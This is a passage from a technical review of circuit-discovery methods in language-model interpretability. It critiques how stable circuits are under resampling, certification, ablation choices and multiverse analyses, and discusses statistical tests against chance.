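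For each edge, they took the mean $\mu_e$ and standard deviation $\sigma_e$ of its scores over $\tau = 10$ bootstrap datasets, and calculated the interval

$$\mu_e \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{\tau}}.$$

They kept the edge if the whole interval lay above a fixed threshold (for a positive mean) or below the negative of that threshold (for a negative mean).

This interval is too narrow to be a 95% confidence interval for the edge's population score, because the standard deviation over bootstrap datasets already estimates the score's standard error and should not be divided by $\sqrt{\tau}$. For an edge with a mean of 0.10 and a bootstrap standard deviation of 0.10, the usual interval runs from −0.10 to 0.30 and includes zero. This interval runs from 0.04 to 0.16 and would keep shrinking with more bootstrap datasets, even without new prompts. The filter therefore removes only the most erratic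 edges.

They evaluated it with two measures from the MIB benchmark, both of which combine faithfulness scores over a range of circuit sizes. The first increases with faithfulness without limit, so a circuit can score higher by leaving out edges that hurt performance. The second measures how far faithfulness is from 1, so a lower score means the circuit behaves more like the full model. On the validation data, using bootstrapping alone to remove edges with unstable signs improved task performance on the first measure in all six combinations of model and task, but on the second measure it made the circuits less like the full model in four. On the name task in Qwen-2.5, the distance from 1 rose from 0.025 to 0.285.

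### Certified Circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, go further and prove a guarantee about changes to the dataset. Their method works with any discovery algorithm, and its components can be neurons or edges:

1. Delete each input from the dataset with probability $d$, independently of the others.
2. Run the discovery algorithm on the remaining inputs.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and estimate each component's inclusion probability, the probability that a run selects it.
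4. Certify a component as "in" if its inclusion probability is above a threshold $\tau$, and as "out" if it is below $1-\tau$. Otherwise abstain.
5. Build the circuit only from components certified as "in".

A statistical test, corrected for the number of components, gives 99.9% confidence that the certified components' true inclusion probabilities are beyond the threshold.

The main ideas come from two earlier methods. In *RS-Del*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) protected a malware detector by classifying many copies of a file, each with random bytes deleted. They proved that random deletion also protects against bytes that an attacker inserts or replaces. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) certifies the label of each pixel in an image separately, so that one unstable pixel doesn't invalidate the result for the others.

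The guarantee covers up to $r$ edits to the dataset, each of which adds, removes or replaces one input:

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1.5-\tau)}{\ln d} \right\rfloor.$$

Suppose someone replaces $r$ inputs. With probability $d^r$, the random deletion removes all of them, and the algorithm then receives the same inputs as it would have from the original dataset. The edits can therefore change a component's inclusion probability by at most $1-d^r$. If that probability starts above $\tau$, it stays above one half as long as $\tau-(1-d^r)$ is at least one half. Solving this for $r$ gives the formula.

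For images, Anani and colleagues used $\tau = 0.95$ and $d = 0.6$, which gives a radius of one edit to a dataset of 50 images. For language tasks they deleted 95% or 99% of the prompts, which gives radii between 8 and 59 on datasets of 100 prompts.

A radius as large as 59 out of 100 requires extremely small subsamples. At a deletion rate of 99%, a subsample contains one prompt on average, and 37% contain none, so the result must depend partly on how the software handles an empty dataset. Apart from that, the certified edges are roughly those that the algorithm would select for almost any single prompt.

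### A gap between the theorem and its proof

The proof shows only that, on any dataset within $r$ edits, each certified component would still appear in more than half of the runs. This is weaker than the theorem as stated, which guarantees that every certified component would be certified again, so the circuit would not change.

The difference can matter after a single edit. Suppose someone replaces one image with another so unusual that the algorithm leaves out neuron A whenever the new image is in the subsample. Neuron A appeared in every run on the original dataset, but it now appears only in the 60% of runs where the random deletion removes the new image. That is a majority but below the 95% threshold, so the method would abstain and drop neuron A from the circuit.

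The weaker guarantee is still useful, because most circuits have none. But it applies to a majority vote, while the published circuits use a much stricter threshold.

### Accuracy of the certified circuits

Anani and colleagues tested their method on ResNet-101, a convolutional image classifier, and on GPT-2 small. For each of 100 ImageNet classes, they found a circuit of channels (groups of neurons that apply the same filter across the image), set all other channels to zero, and measured accuracy on images of that class. For GPT-2 small, they used EAP-IG and new prompts. The table gives each circuit's best accuracy over a range of sizes and the share of components it contains at that size.

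| Test data | Full model | Baseline circuit | Certified circuit | Baseline size | Certified size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70% | 33.6% |
| ImageNet-C (blurred) | 57% | 72% | 92% | 70% | 41.6% |
| OOD-CV (unusual settings and poses) | 20% | 73% | 93% | 40% | 26.9% |
| ImageNet-A (hard natural images) | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40% | 34.2% |
| ImageNet-O (objects outside ImageNet's classes) | 81% | 93% | 98% | 70% | 41.7% |
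| Names | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30% | 12.9% |
| Names, with distractors | 98% | 99% | 100% | 80% | 48.7% |
| Names, harder version | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20% | 12.5% |
| Harder version, with distractors | 79% | 85% | 91% | 30% | 29.7% |
| Greater-than | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4% | 1.0% |
| Greater-than, with distractors | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4% | 0.8% |

The image results are much weaker than they look, because accuracy here counts only images of the circuit's own class. A "crocodile" circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%. Removing channels can raise the score just by removing evidence for other classes, which would explain how a circuit can reach 94% on ImageNet-A when the full model reaches 7%.

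The problem is especially clear on ImageNet-O, whose objects belong to none of ImageNet's classes. Any ImageNet label is therefore wrong, yet certified circuits gave the label counted as correct 98% of the time. Testing each circuit on images of other classes would show how much of the improvement comes from a bias toward its own class. The result on ordinary ImageNet has another weakness, since Anani and colleagues measured it on the same images they used to find the circuits.

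The gains also depend on the architecture. In a vision transformer, the best accuracies of certified and baseline circuits differed by at most about two percentage points.

The language results are more convincing, although the accuracy gains are small. On the harder name task with distractors, the improvement from 85% to 91% is six prompts out of 100, and the researchers chose the deletion rate and threshold that worked best on each task. The main finding is the reduction in size. On greater-than, certification removed about three quarters of the edges without lowering accuracy, so most of the baseline circuit's edges were unnecessary for these prompts.

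Anani and colleagues also compared certification with majority voting on the same 1,000 subsamples of images. Voting improved on the baseline, but by less than certification did. Averaging over subsamples therefore explains only part of certification's gain, and the stricter threshold must account for the rest. Because the comparison uses the same accuracy measure, it cannot show whether the stricter threshold removes irrelevant channels or evidence for rival classes.

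### The test with 40 seeds

To test stability, Anani and colleagues ran the whole procedure 40 times on each of 100 ImageNet classes, with a different random seed each time. The mean Jaccard index between runs was 0.973, and it stayed above 0.95 even for the ten least stable classes. They contrast this with the instability that Méloux and colleagues found in EAP-IG circuits.

But the seeds changed only which images the procedure deleted, and every run started from the same 50 images. With 1,000 subsamples, an inclusion probability of 95% has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, so nearly all components should get the same decision each time. The test shows that 1,000 subsamples are enough for a reproducible answer on one dataset. Méloux and colleagues ran a harder test by changing the dataset itself.

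In another experiment, Anani and colleagues changed the images, finding circuits on ImageNet and then on each of the four shifted datasets. Certified circuits generally overlapped more across datasets than baseline circuits did, though on ImageNet-O the overlap varied widely between classes for both. They made this comparison at the circuit sizes where certification improved accuracy most over the baseline, and those sizes may not be typical. Comparing circuits found on two separate sets of 50 ordinary images per class would show how much of the remaining difference comes from sampling alone.

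### A stable edge may be wrong

An edge can appear in nearly every subsample because the whole dataset is biased. Suppose 48 of 50 husky photographs show snow. Almost every subsample will consist mostly of snowy pictures, so a neuron that responds to snow will have an inclusion probability near 100%. Certification would keep that neuron even if one photograph were replaced.

In a circuit for digital watches, Anani and colleagues found that the certified neurons responded to watch faces and dials, while those the method abstained on responded mainly to hands and wrists. They conclude that certification removes spurious cues. A more cautious reading is that it removes cues that vary within the dataset. Hands appear in only some pictures of watches, so neurons that respond to them enter the circuit for some subsamples and not others. If every picture had shown a wrist, a wrist neuron would probably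 have been certified.

### A necessary edge may be unstable

The filter can also remove too many edges when two routes are interchangeable, as majority voting can. If the discovery method keeps one of two equivalent heads in 55% of runs and the other in 45%, a required frequency of 90% removes both. The filtered circuit then fails at the task, even though every run found a circuit that worked.

The danger is greatest with methods like ACDC that prune one edge at a time, because methods that score each edge separately often keep both interchangeable routes or neither. The universal core that Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted with ACDC shows how much a strict filter can reduce accuracy, whether the missing edges were interchangeable or left out by chance.

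As a remedy, Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest recording how often a run selects at least one member of a related group. For the two heads this frequency is 100%, so the researcher would know that the circuit needs one of them. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) develops stability selection for groups of similar variables. In a circuit, the researcher would first have to find the groups, for example by looking for sets of edges where nearly every run includes at least one but few runs include more than one. Measuring the filtered circuit's faithfulness would at least show that something is missing.

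### Edits to a dataset and new distributions

A certificate for $r$ edits covers any replacement inputs, but at most $r$ of them, whereas a new distribution can replace the entire dataset. For the image circuits, the certificate covers a change to one image in 50, so it gives no assurance about a dataset of cartoons or night-time photographs. Accuracy on shifted data is empirical evidence, separate from the certificate.

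A circuit can be stable within one distribution and different in another, as Wu and colleagues found for prompt templates. Subsampling a mixed dataset can hide this difference. If 90% of the prompts follow template A and the rest follow template B, an edge that matters only for A will appear in almost every run on a reasonably large subsample, and drawing more subsamples won't reveal that it depends on the template. Running the filter separately on each template would give the edge a frequency near 100% for A and near zero for B.

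## Input choice compared with other analytic choices and with chance

Stability filters resample the clean prompts, but the researcher also has to choose the corrupted ones. Méloux and colleagues measured how much circuits depend on this choice and on other settings.

### Changing the corrupted input

Researchers made corrupted inputs for GPT-2 small by adding random noise to the embeddings of the clean prompts, at nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The Jaccard index between circuits varied most, relative to its mean, at an amplitude of about 0.2. They conclude that a circuit depends on the strength of the corruption and recommend reporting how it changes over a range of strengths.

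The strength of the noise matters if components respond to it differently. Suppose patching edge 1 has an effect equal to the noise amplitude until it levels off at 0.3. Patching edge 2 has no effect up to an amplitude of 0.2, then an effect that grows twice as fast as the amplitude. At an amplitude of 0.1 their effects are 0.1 and 0, while at an amplitude of 1 they are 0.3 and 1.6. A circuit limited to one edge would contain edge 1 at the low amplitude and edge 2 at the high one, although the clean prompts are the same.

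The peak at 0.2 is only indirect evidence of this, because it seems to describe how much circuits vary between random draws of noise at a single amplitude. Circuits could be identical across draws at each of two amplitudes and still share no edges between the two amplitudes. Computing the index between circuits from different amplitudes would settle the question.

### Seven versions of one method

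Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and ran seven versions of the discovery method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The versions differ in how they estimate an edge's score, how they combine scores over prompts, and what replaces the clean activation. They include EAP, the usual EAP-IG, an EAP-IG variant that moves between clean and corrupted internal activations instead of between clean and corrupted inputs, and a shortcut that averages the gradient at the two ends of the path.

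The table gives each circuit's Jaccard index with the "median circuit" of the seven, with its number of edges in brackets. For every task, the median circuit is identical to at least one of the seven.

| Score | Combined by | Replacement | Greater-than | Names | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | sum | corrupted | 0.42 (23) | 0.29 (3) | 0.54 (18) |
| EAP-IG, activations | sum | corrupted | 0.10 (17) | 0.13 (12) | 0.53 (24) |
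| EAP-IG, inputs | median | corrupted | 0.09 (10) | 1 (6) | 0.84 (21) |
| EAP-IG, inputs | sum | average | 1 (28) | 0.18 (7) | 0.96 (24) |
| EAP-IG, inputs | sum | average by position | 0.30 (33) | 1 (6) | 0.81 (22) |
| EAP-IG, inputs | sum | corrupted | 0.57 (16) | 0.18 (7) | 1 (25) |
| Two ends only | sum | corrupted | 0.42 (16) | 0.07 (9) | 0.58 (16) |

The lowest index, 0.07, is for a nine-edge circuit and a six-edge circuit that share one edge. Differences in size explain only some of the low values. The 10-edge circuit for greater-than shares three edges with the 28-edge median circuit, which gives an index of 0.09. If all ten edges were shared, the index would be 0.36. In the base version of Llama, one 448-edge circuit for the name task contains all seven edges of the median circuit, but the difference in size makes the index even lower, at 0.016.

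Switching from the sum to the median of each edge's scores across prompts can change a circuit, because high scores on a minority of prompts have little effect on the median. If edge A scores 5 on one prompt in five and 0 on the rest, while edge B scores 0.5 on all of them, A has the larger sum but B has the larger median. Using the median would therefore remove an edge that matters only for an uncommon template.

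These differences are roughly comparable to the effect of resampling. Without the circuits identical to the median, the average index is 0.31 for greater-than, 0.17 for names and 0.71 for agreement, compared with 0.33, 0.34 and 0.69 for the bootstrap in the same model. Using a different version of the method thus changed the circuit about as much as resampling the dataset did for greater-than and agreement, and more for names. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since the bootstrap figures average over all pairs of circuits. But their similarity suggests that changes of method may largely affect the same borderline edges as changes of sample.

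On greater-than, six of the seven circuits disagree with the full model on 19% or 20% of inputs, and the five that use corrupted activations have the same KL divergence from the model to two significant figures. Their KL divergences also match to two figures on the name task, where all five disagree with the model on 69% of inputs. These circuits may be so small that the corrupted activations outside them determine the output, whichever edges the circuits contain. In that case, their similar scores would not show that they are functionally equivalent.

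### How the replacement defines the task

Two years earlier, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reported a similar sensitivity in the evaluation of circuits. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders tested the same hand-mapped name circuit in GPT-2 small in different ways. In the original test, the circuit recovered 87% of the right name's lead over the wrong one. Patching edges instead of whole heads raised the score, in one version to well over 100%. Using activations from another prompt instead of an average over many prompts lowered it.

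Two of their variations were choices of data. The circuit scored higher on prompts with one order of the names than with the other, and its score rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the average activations. They also found that no two of seven published studies used the same patching procedure.

A different replacement can change which circuit is correct. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders showed this with Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer, so researchers know exactly what the network does. One such network computes, at each position in a text, the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each character.

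An edge that carries only a token's position has the same activation at that position in every prompt, so replacing the activation with one from another prompt changes nothing and the edge looks unnecessary. Replacing it with zeros removes the positional information, so the edge looks essential. Earlier researchers judged three discovery methods against the circuit needed when activations are replaced with zeros, and all three seemed to make mistakes. However, the methods used or approximated replacement from other prompts. When they were judged against the circuit for that kind of replacement, and two of them were adapted to score edges directly, all three scored perfectly.

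The same distinction applies to the name task. If zeros replace all activations outside the circuit, the circuit must include whatever makes the model produce a name at all. If the replacements come from prompts of the same form with other names, the circuit needs only the part that picks the right name. We should therefore expect little overlap between two such circuits, and low overlap isn't a sign that either is unreliable.

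### A grid of 15,840 specifications

A multiverse analysis runs every combination of defensible choices and reports the spread of results, so it can show interactions between settings that changing one at a time would miss. The approach comes from psychology, where researchers had found that analysts free to choose among reasonable settings could make almost anything look statistically significant.

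Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, applied it to the name task in GPT-2 small. Mahale wanted to know whether two competent analysts would describe the same system in the same way, because the European Union's AI Act requires technical documentation of high-risk systems. The study is a preprint by a single author and covers one model and one task. When it appeared in August 2026, a plan to replicate it on Pythia-160M had been published, but there were no results yet.

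Mahale pre-registered the grid, which means publishing the analysis plan before the main run. It crosses seven choices, with every option taken from published software:

- the discovery objective, which determines the edge scores (seven options, one of which crashed on every run)
- the ablation, or what replaces the clean activation (seven)
- the source of the corrupted prompts (four, for the five ablations that use them)
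- the metric for judging a circuit (four)
- the threshold a circuit must reach on that metric (three)
- the variant of the prompts (two)
- the random seed, which selects the prompts in the sample (five)

Without the objective that crashed, this gives 15,840 combinations, or specifications. In 8,279 of them no circuit reached the threshold, which leaves 7,561. The losses varied widely across the four metrics. Of the 3,960 specifications that used comprehensiveness, which measures the damage from removing the circuit, 3,947 remained. Of the 3,960 that used sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit performs alone, 877 remained. Just over half of the remaining circuits therefore come from comprehensiveness.

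### The flip rate

A fixed piece of code then turned each circuit into a claim about where in the model the behaviour happens (early, middle or late layers) and how many components it involves (sparse, moderate or distributed). The flip rate $F$ is the probability that two different specifications, picked at random, lead to different claims. If $n_c$ of the $N$ specifications lead to claim $c$,

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

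If five of ten specifications lead to "early", three to "late" and two to "middle", the flip rate is 1 − (20 + 6 + 2)/90, or 0.69. If all nine possible claims were equally common in a large grid, it would be 0.89.

Mahale found a flip rate of 0.732. The most common claim, from 41% of the specifications, was that the behaviour was distributed and located in early layers. The next most common, from 28%, was that it was sparse and located in late layers. Pairs of circuits had a mean Jaccard index of 0.14, and half had an index of 0.04 or less.

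To see which choices matter, Mahale fixed each one in turn, counting only pairs of specifications that agree on it:

| Choice held fixed | Remaining flip rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | 0.594 | 0.138 |
| Ablation | 0.701 | 0.030 |
| Discovery objective | 0.702 | 0.030 |
| Threshold | 0.707 | 0.025 |
| Source of corrupted prompts | 0.709 | 0.022 |
| Prompt variant | 0.723 | 0.008 |
| Seed (which prompts are sampled) | 0.731 | 0.001 |

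On this evidence, the choice of input data seems to matter far less than the analyst's other choices. The three data choices are at the bottom of the table, and drawing a different sample of prompts appears to make almost no difference.

### Why fixing one choice can understate its effect

The reductions in the table do not measure what happens when an analyst changes one choice and nothing else. Write $d$ for the share of pairs that differ in a given choice, $F_{\text{diff}}$ for the flip rate among those pairs, and $F_{\text{same}}$ for the flip rate among the rest. The overall flip rate is the weighted average of the two, so

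$$\text{reduction} = F - F_{\text{same}} = d\,(F_{\text{diff}} - F_{\text{same}}).$$

With two prompt variants, about half of all pairs already share a variant, which halves the reduction. More importantly, nearly all the pairs used to compute both flip rates also differ in several other choices. Their claims already disagree about three quarters of the time, so one more difference can add little disagreement.

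An interaction between two choices can also hide the effect of each. Suppose a claim is "early" when choices A and B match and "late" when they don't, and each choice has two equally common options. In a large grid the flip rate is 50%, and fixing either choice leaves it at 50% because the other still varies. Neither choice would seem to have any effect, although changing either one alone always flips the claim.

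Something similar may be true of the corrupted prompts. Fixing their source lowers the flip rate by only 0.022, but the combination of source and ablation accounts for 79% of the variation in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale). Fixing circuit size lowers the flip rate to 0.275, a much larger reduction than fixing any of the seven choices.

The direct way to measure the effect of the seed is to compare specifications that differ only in the seed. Each group of such specifications has at most five members, and Mahale found that the study's method for computing confidence intervals fails for groups that small. An average over many groups would still be informative.

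The flip rate is also a coarse measure. A new sample of prompts could replace half of a circuit's edges without moving the behaviour from early to late layers or changing the circuit's size class, so a reduction of 0.001 is compatible with the large changes in edges that Méloux and colleagues found with the bootstrap. The grid gives good evidence that standardising the inputs would not make analysts agree on the claim, but only weak evidence about whether a circuit's edges stay the same when the inputs change.

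### How circuit size reversed the comparison with random circuits

Mahale also compared the flip rate with chance. For every discovered circuit, the study drew a random set of edges of the same size and used the same code to turn it into a claim, repeating this 1,000 times. The random circuits had a flip rate of 0.677, lower than the 0.732 of the discovered ones. On these figures alone, circuit discovery appears to produce less consistent claims than picking edges at random.

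When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the order reversed, with 0.275 for discovered circuits and 0.423 for random ones. About four fifths of the pairs in the pooled comparison join circuits of different sizes, and size is part of the claim. The breakdown by size also shows a peculiarity of large random circuits:

| Edges | Flip rate, discovered | Flip rate, random |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.454 | 0.733 |
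| 50 | 0.464 | 0.731 |
| 200 | 0.512 | 0.637 |
| 500 | 0.426 | 0.142 |
| 1,000 | 0.513 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 0.571 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

A random set of 1,000 or more edges touches all 156 heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small, so it always leads to the same claim. This perfect agreement lowers the random flip rate in the pooled comparison.

The comparison at equal size is fairer, but its average also combines opposite results. Discovered circuits are more consistent than random ones from 10 to 200 edges and less consistent from 500 to 2,000. They are more consistent on average because 53% of the equal-size pairs are pairs of 10-edge circuits. Another 36% are pairs of 10,000-edge circuits, which add no flips for either discovered or random circuits. The safest conclusion is that small discovered circuits carry some information about where the behaviour happens. For large circuits, the flip rate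 of random edges is too artificial to be a useful standard.

The analyst's choice of metric and threshold determines circuit size, so holding size fixed removes some of the real disagreement between analysts along with the distortion. Mahale therefore reports results with and without size held fixed, plus a stricter version that also drops size from the claim. Even then, two circuits of the same size lead to different conclusions about the layers 27% of the time.

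### Cohen's kappa

Circuits with different edges could still do the same thing, as Bayat Makou and colleagues argued from their experiments with rare and common words. Mahale tested this by recording which prompts each circuit answered correctly. On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts.

Raw agreement can be high by chance. If two circuits are each right on 90% of prompts and their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

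$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Kappa is 0 if the circuits agree only as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they always agree. In the example, an observed agreement of 82% gives a kappa of 0, and 90% gives 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015. Kappa stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size, even though raw agreement rose from 52% for the smallest circuits to 92% for the largest.

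Mahale takes this as an answer to the claim that different circuits are functionally equivalent. It does show that the circuits in the grid are not all interchangeable, but the two studies differ too much for one to refute the other. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only the words, used one discovery method with a fixed threshold for each model, and worked mostly with circuits that kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. The grid also varies the method, the ablation and the circuit size, and many of its circuits barely work. A third of them have only 10 edges. The smallest circuits were right about 51% of the time, which is close to guessing between two names, and two circuits that guess will have a kappa near zero for that reason alone.

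Accurate circuits can have a low kappa even when they agree on most prompts. If two circuits are each wrong on 5% of prompts and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 90.5% of prompts, but kappa is 0. They would count as equivalent in a transfer test, because each reaches 95% accuracy. Whether the low kappa is evidence of different mechanisms depends on what causes the mistakes. Circuits that share a mechanism should tend to fail on the same prompts, which would raise kappa, but side effects of patching could cause random mistakes that keep kappa low even when the mechanism is shared.

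The seed and the prompt variant both change the prompts, and the preprint doesn't explain how it matched prompts between circuits from different samples. If it compared the tenth prompt of one sample with the tenth of another, kappa would be near zero for those pairs regardless of how the circuits behaved. A better test of functional equivalence under new inputs would run accurate circuits that differ only in the seed on one common set of prompts, and compute both kappa and the loss in accuracy.

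### Testing one circuit against chance

A researcher with a single circuit can also test whether it is better than chance. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* describes five such tests. Each starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that the researcher rejects only if the data would be very unlikely under it. Shi and colleagues applied the tests to two circuits compiled with Tracr and four from the literature: the name and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small, a copying circuit in a two-layer transformer, and a circuit that completes Python function documentation in a four-layer transformer.

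| Test | Null hypothesis | A circuit passes if the test | Result for the four circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Circuit beats full model on 40–60% of inputs | keeps the null | All fail |
| Independence | The model's score without the circuit is unrelated to its normal score | keeps the null | Copying passes, the others fail |
| Minimality | Removing any edge of the circuit matters more than removing a superfluous edge, in over 90% of comparisons | keeps the null | Copying passes, names and greater-than fail, Python is unclear |
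| Sufficiency | Circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90% of the time | rejects the null | All pass for some sizes of random circuit |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one at most 90% of the time | rejects the null | All pass against random circuits from the rest of the model |

The equivalence test checks whether the circuit performs the task as well as the full model. The circuits fell far short, beating the model on 3% of inputs for copying, 7% for greater-than, 10% for Python and 24% for names. A circuit that passed could still produce outputs unlike the model's, because it could do much better than the model on half of the inputs and much worse on the other half.

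The independence test checks whether anything relevant remains in the model after the researcher removes the circuit. A circuit with only one of two interchangeable heads may be perfectly faithful, but it should fail this test, because the rest of the model can still do the task.

Testing whether a circuit is minimal requires knowing how much a superfluous edge matters. Shi and colleagues estimated this by adding a random path to the circuit and then removing one of the path's edges, up to 10,000 times. They could delete about half of the greater-than circuit's edges and a fifth of the name circuit's with little loss of faithfulness. They list the Python circuit as minimal in the main text, but report in the appendix that fewer than half of its edges could be distinguished from superfluous ones.

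The first three tests are easier to pass with little data, because a small sample rarely provides enough evidence to reject anything. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real flaw.

The sufficiency and partial necessity tests compare the circuit with 100 random ones. To pass, it must win at least 96 comparisons, because a circuit with a true win rate of 90% would win that many or more only 2.4% of the time. The name and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, and the other two were more faithful than random circuits with 30% of the edges. The partial necessity result can depend on how the random circuits are chosen. The Python circuit no longer passed when they could be drawn from anywhere in the model, including the Python circuit itself.

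The corrupted inputs affect these tests too. When the replacement activations came from corrupted prompts, removing the whole model did less damage on the names and greater-than tasks than removing just the circuit, which makes little sense if damage measures importance. This did not happen when the replacement activations were zeros.

### Testing the method on randomised networks

Random circuits show whether a circuit is special within its network, but not whether the method would have found something equally impressive in a network that had learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) addresses this second question. Its title refers to a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for testing thousands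 of locations.

Their control is to replace the network's trained weights with random ones, run the same method, and record the same measure of success $T$. After doing this $B$ times, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks with } T \text{ at least as high as in the real one}}{B + 1}.$$

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. The test was tried on probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from a network's activations. In BERT, probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing at every layer, but they weren't significantly better than probes on randomised versions of BERT at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, beat those on the random networks only in the middle layers.

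Random layers scramble the words' embeddings without erasing them, so a probe can still pick up words like "terrible". In a more direct demonstration, probes on Pythia-160M's embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the locations of named places, and still explained about 38% after the embeddings passed through randomised layers. Probes on the trained layers did significantly better than those on the randomised layers by the end of the network, so training adds some information about location, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

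Hu and Tian's comparison with untrained networks was an early control of this kind, and NDGs passed it. For circuits, the measure of success could be faithfulness, but a fully randomised network cannot do the task. Its output therefore hardly changes between clean and corrupted prompts, and a faithfulness ratio would divide by almost zero. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests milder controls, such as randomising only one block or using a partly trained version of the model. The first can test whether a result depends on that block, and the second whether it depends on the later stages of training.

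### A chance comparison for new inputs

None of these tests measures whether a circuit stays the same when the inputs change. The hypothesis tests keep the circuit fixed and vary the circuits or edges it is compared with, and the randomised-network test varies the weights. A circuit could pass all of them even if another sample of prompts would have produced different edges.

A permutation test could fill this gap. For example, a researcher might find one circuit on 500 prompts about sport and another on 500 prompts about law, with a Jaccard index of 0.5 between them. The null hypothesis is that the subject makes no difference. The researcher pools the 1,000 prompts and, 99 times, splits them at random into two sets of 500, finds a circuit on each set and computes the index between the two circuits. If every random split gives an index above 0.5, the p-value is 1/100, and sampling error is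 an unlikely explanation for the difference between the original circuits. With EAP-IG the test would take little extra compute, because every split can reuse the same saved scores. The discovery method, corrupted prompts and circuit size must stay the same throughout, or the test would mix their effects with those of the subject.
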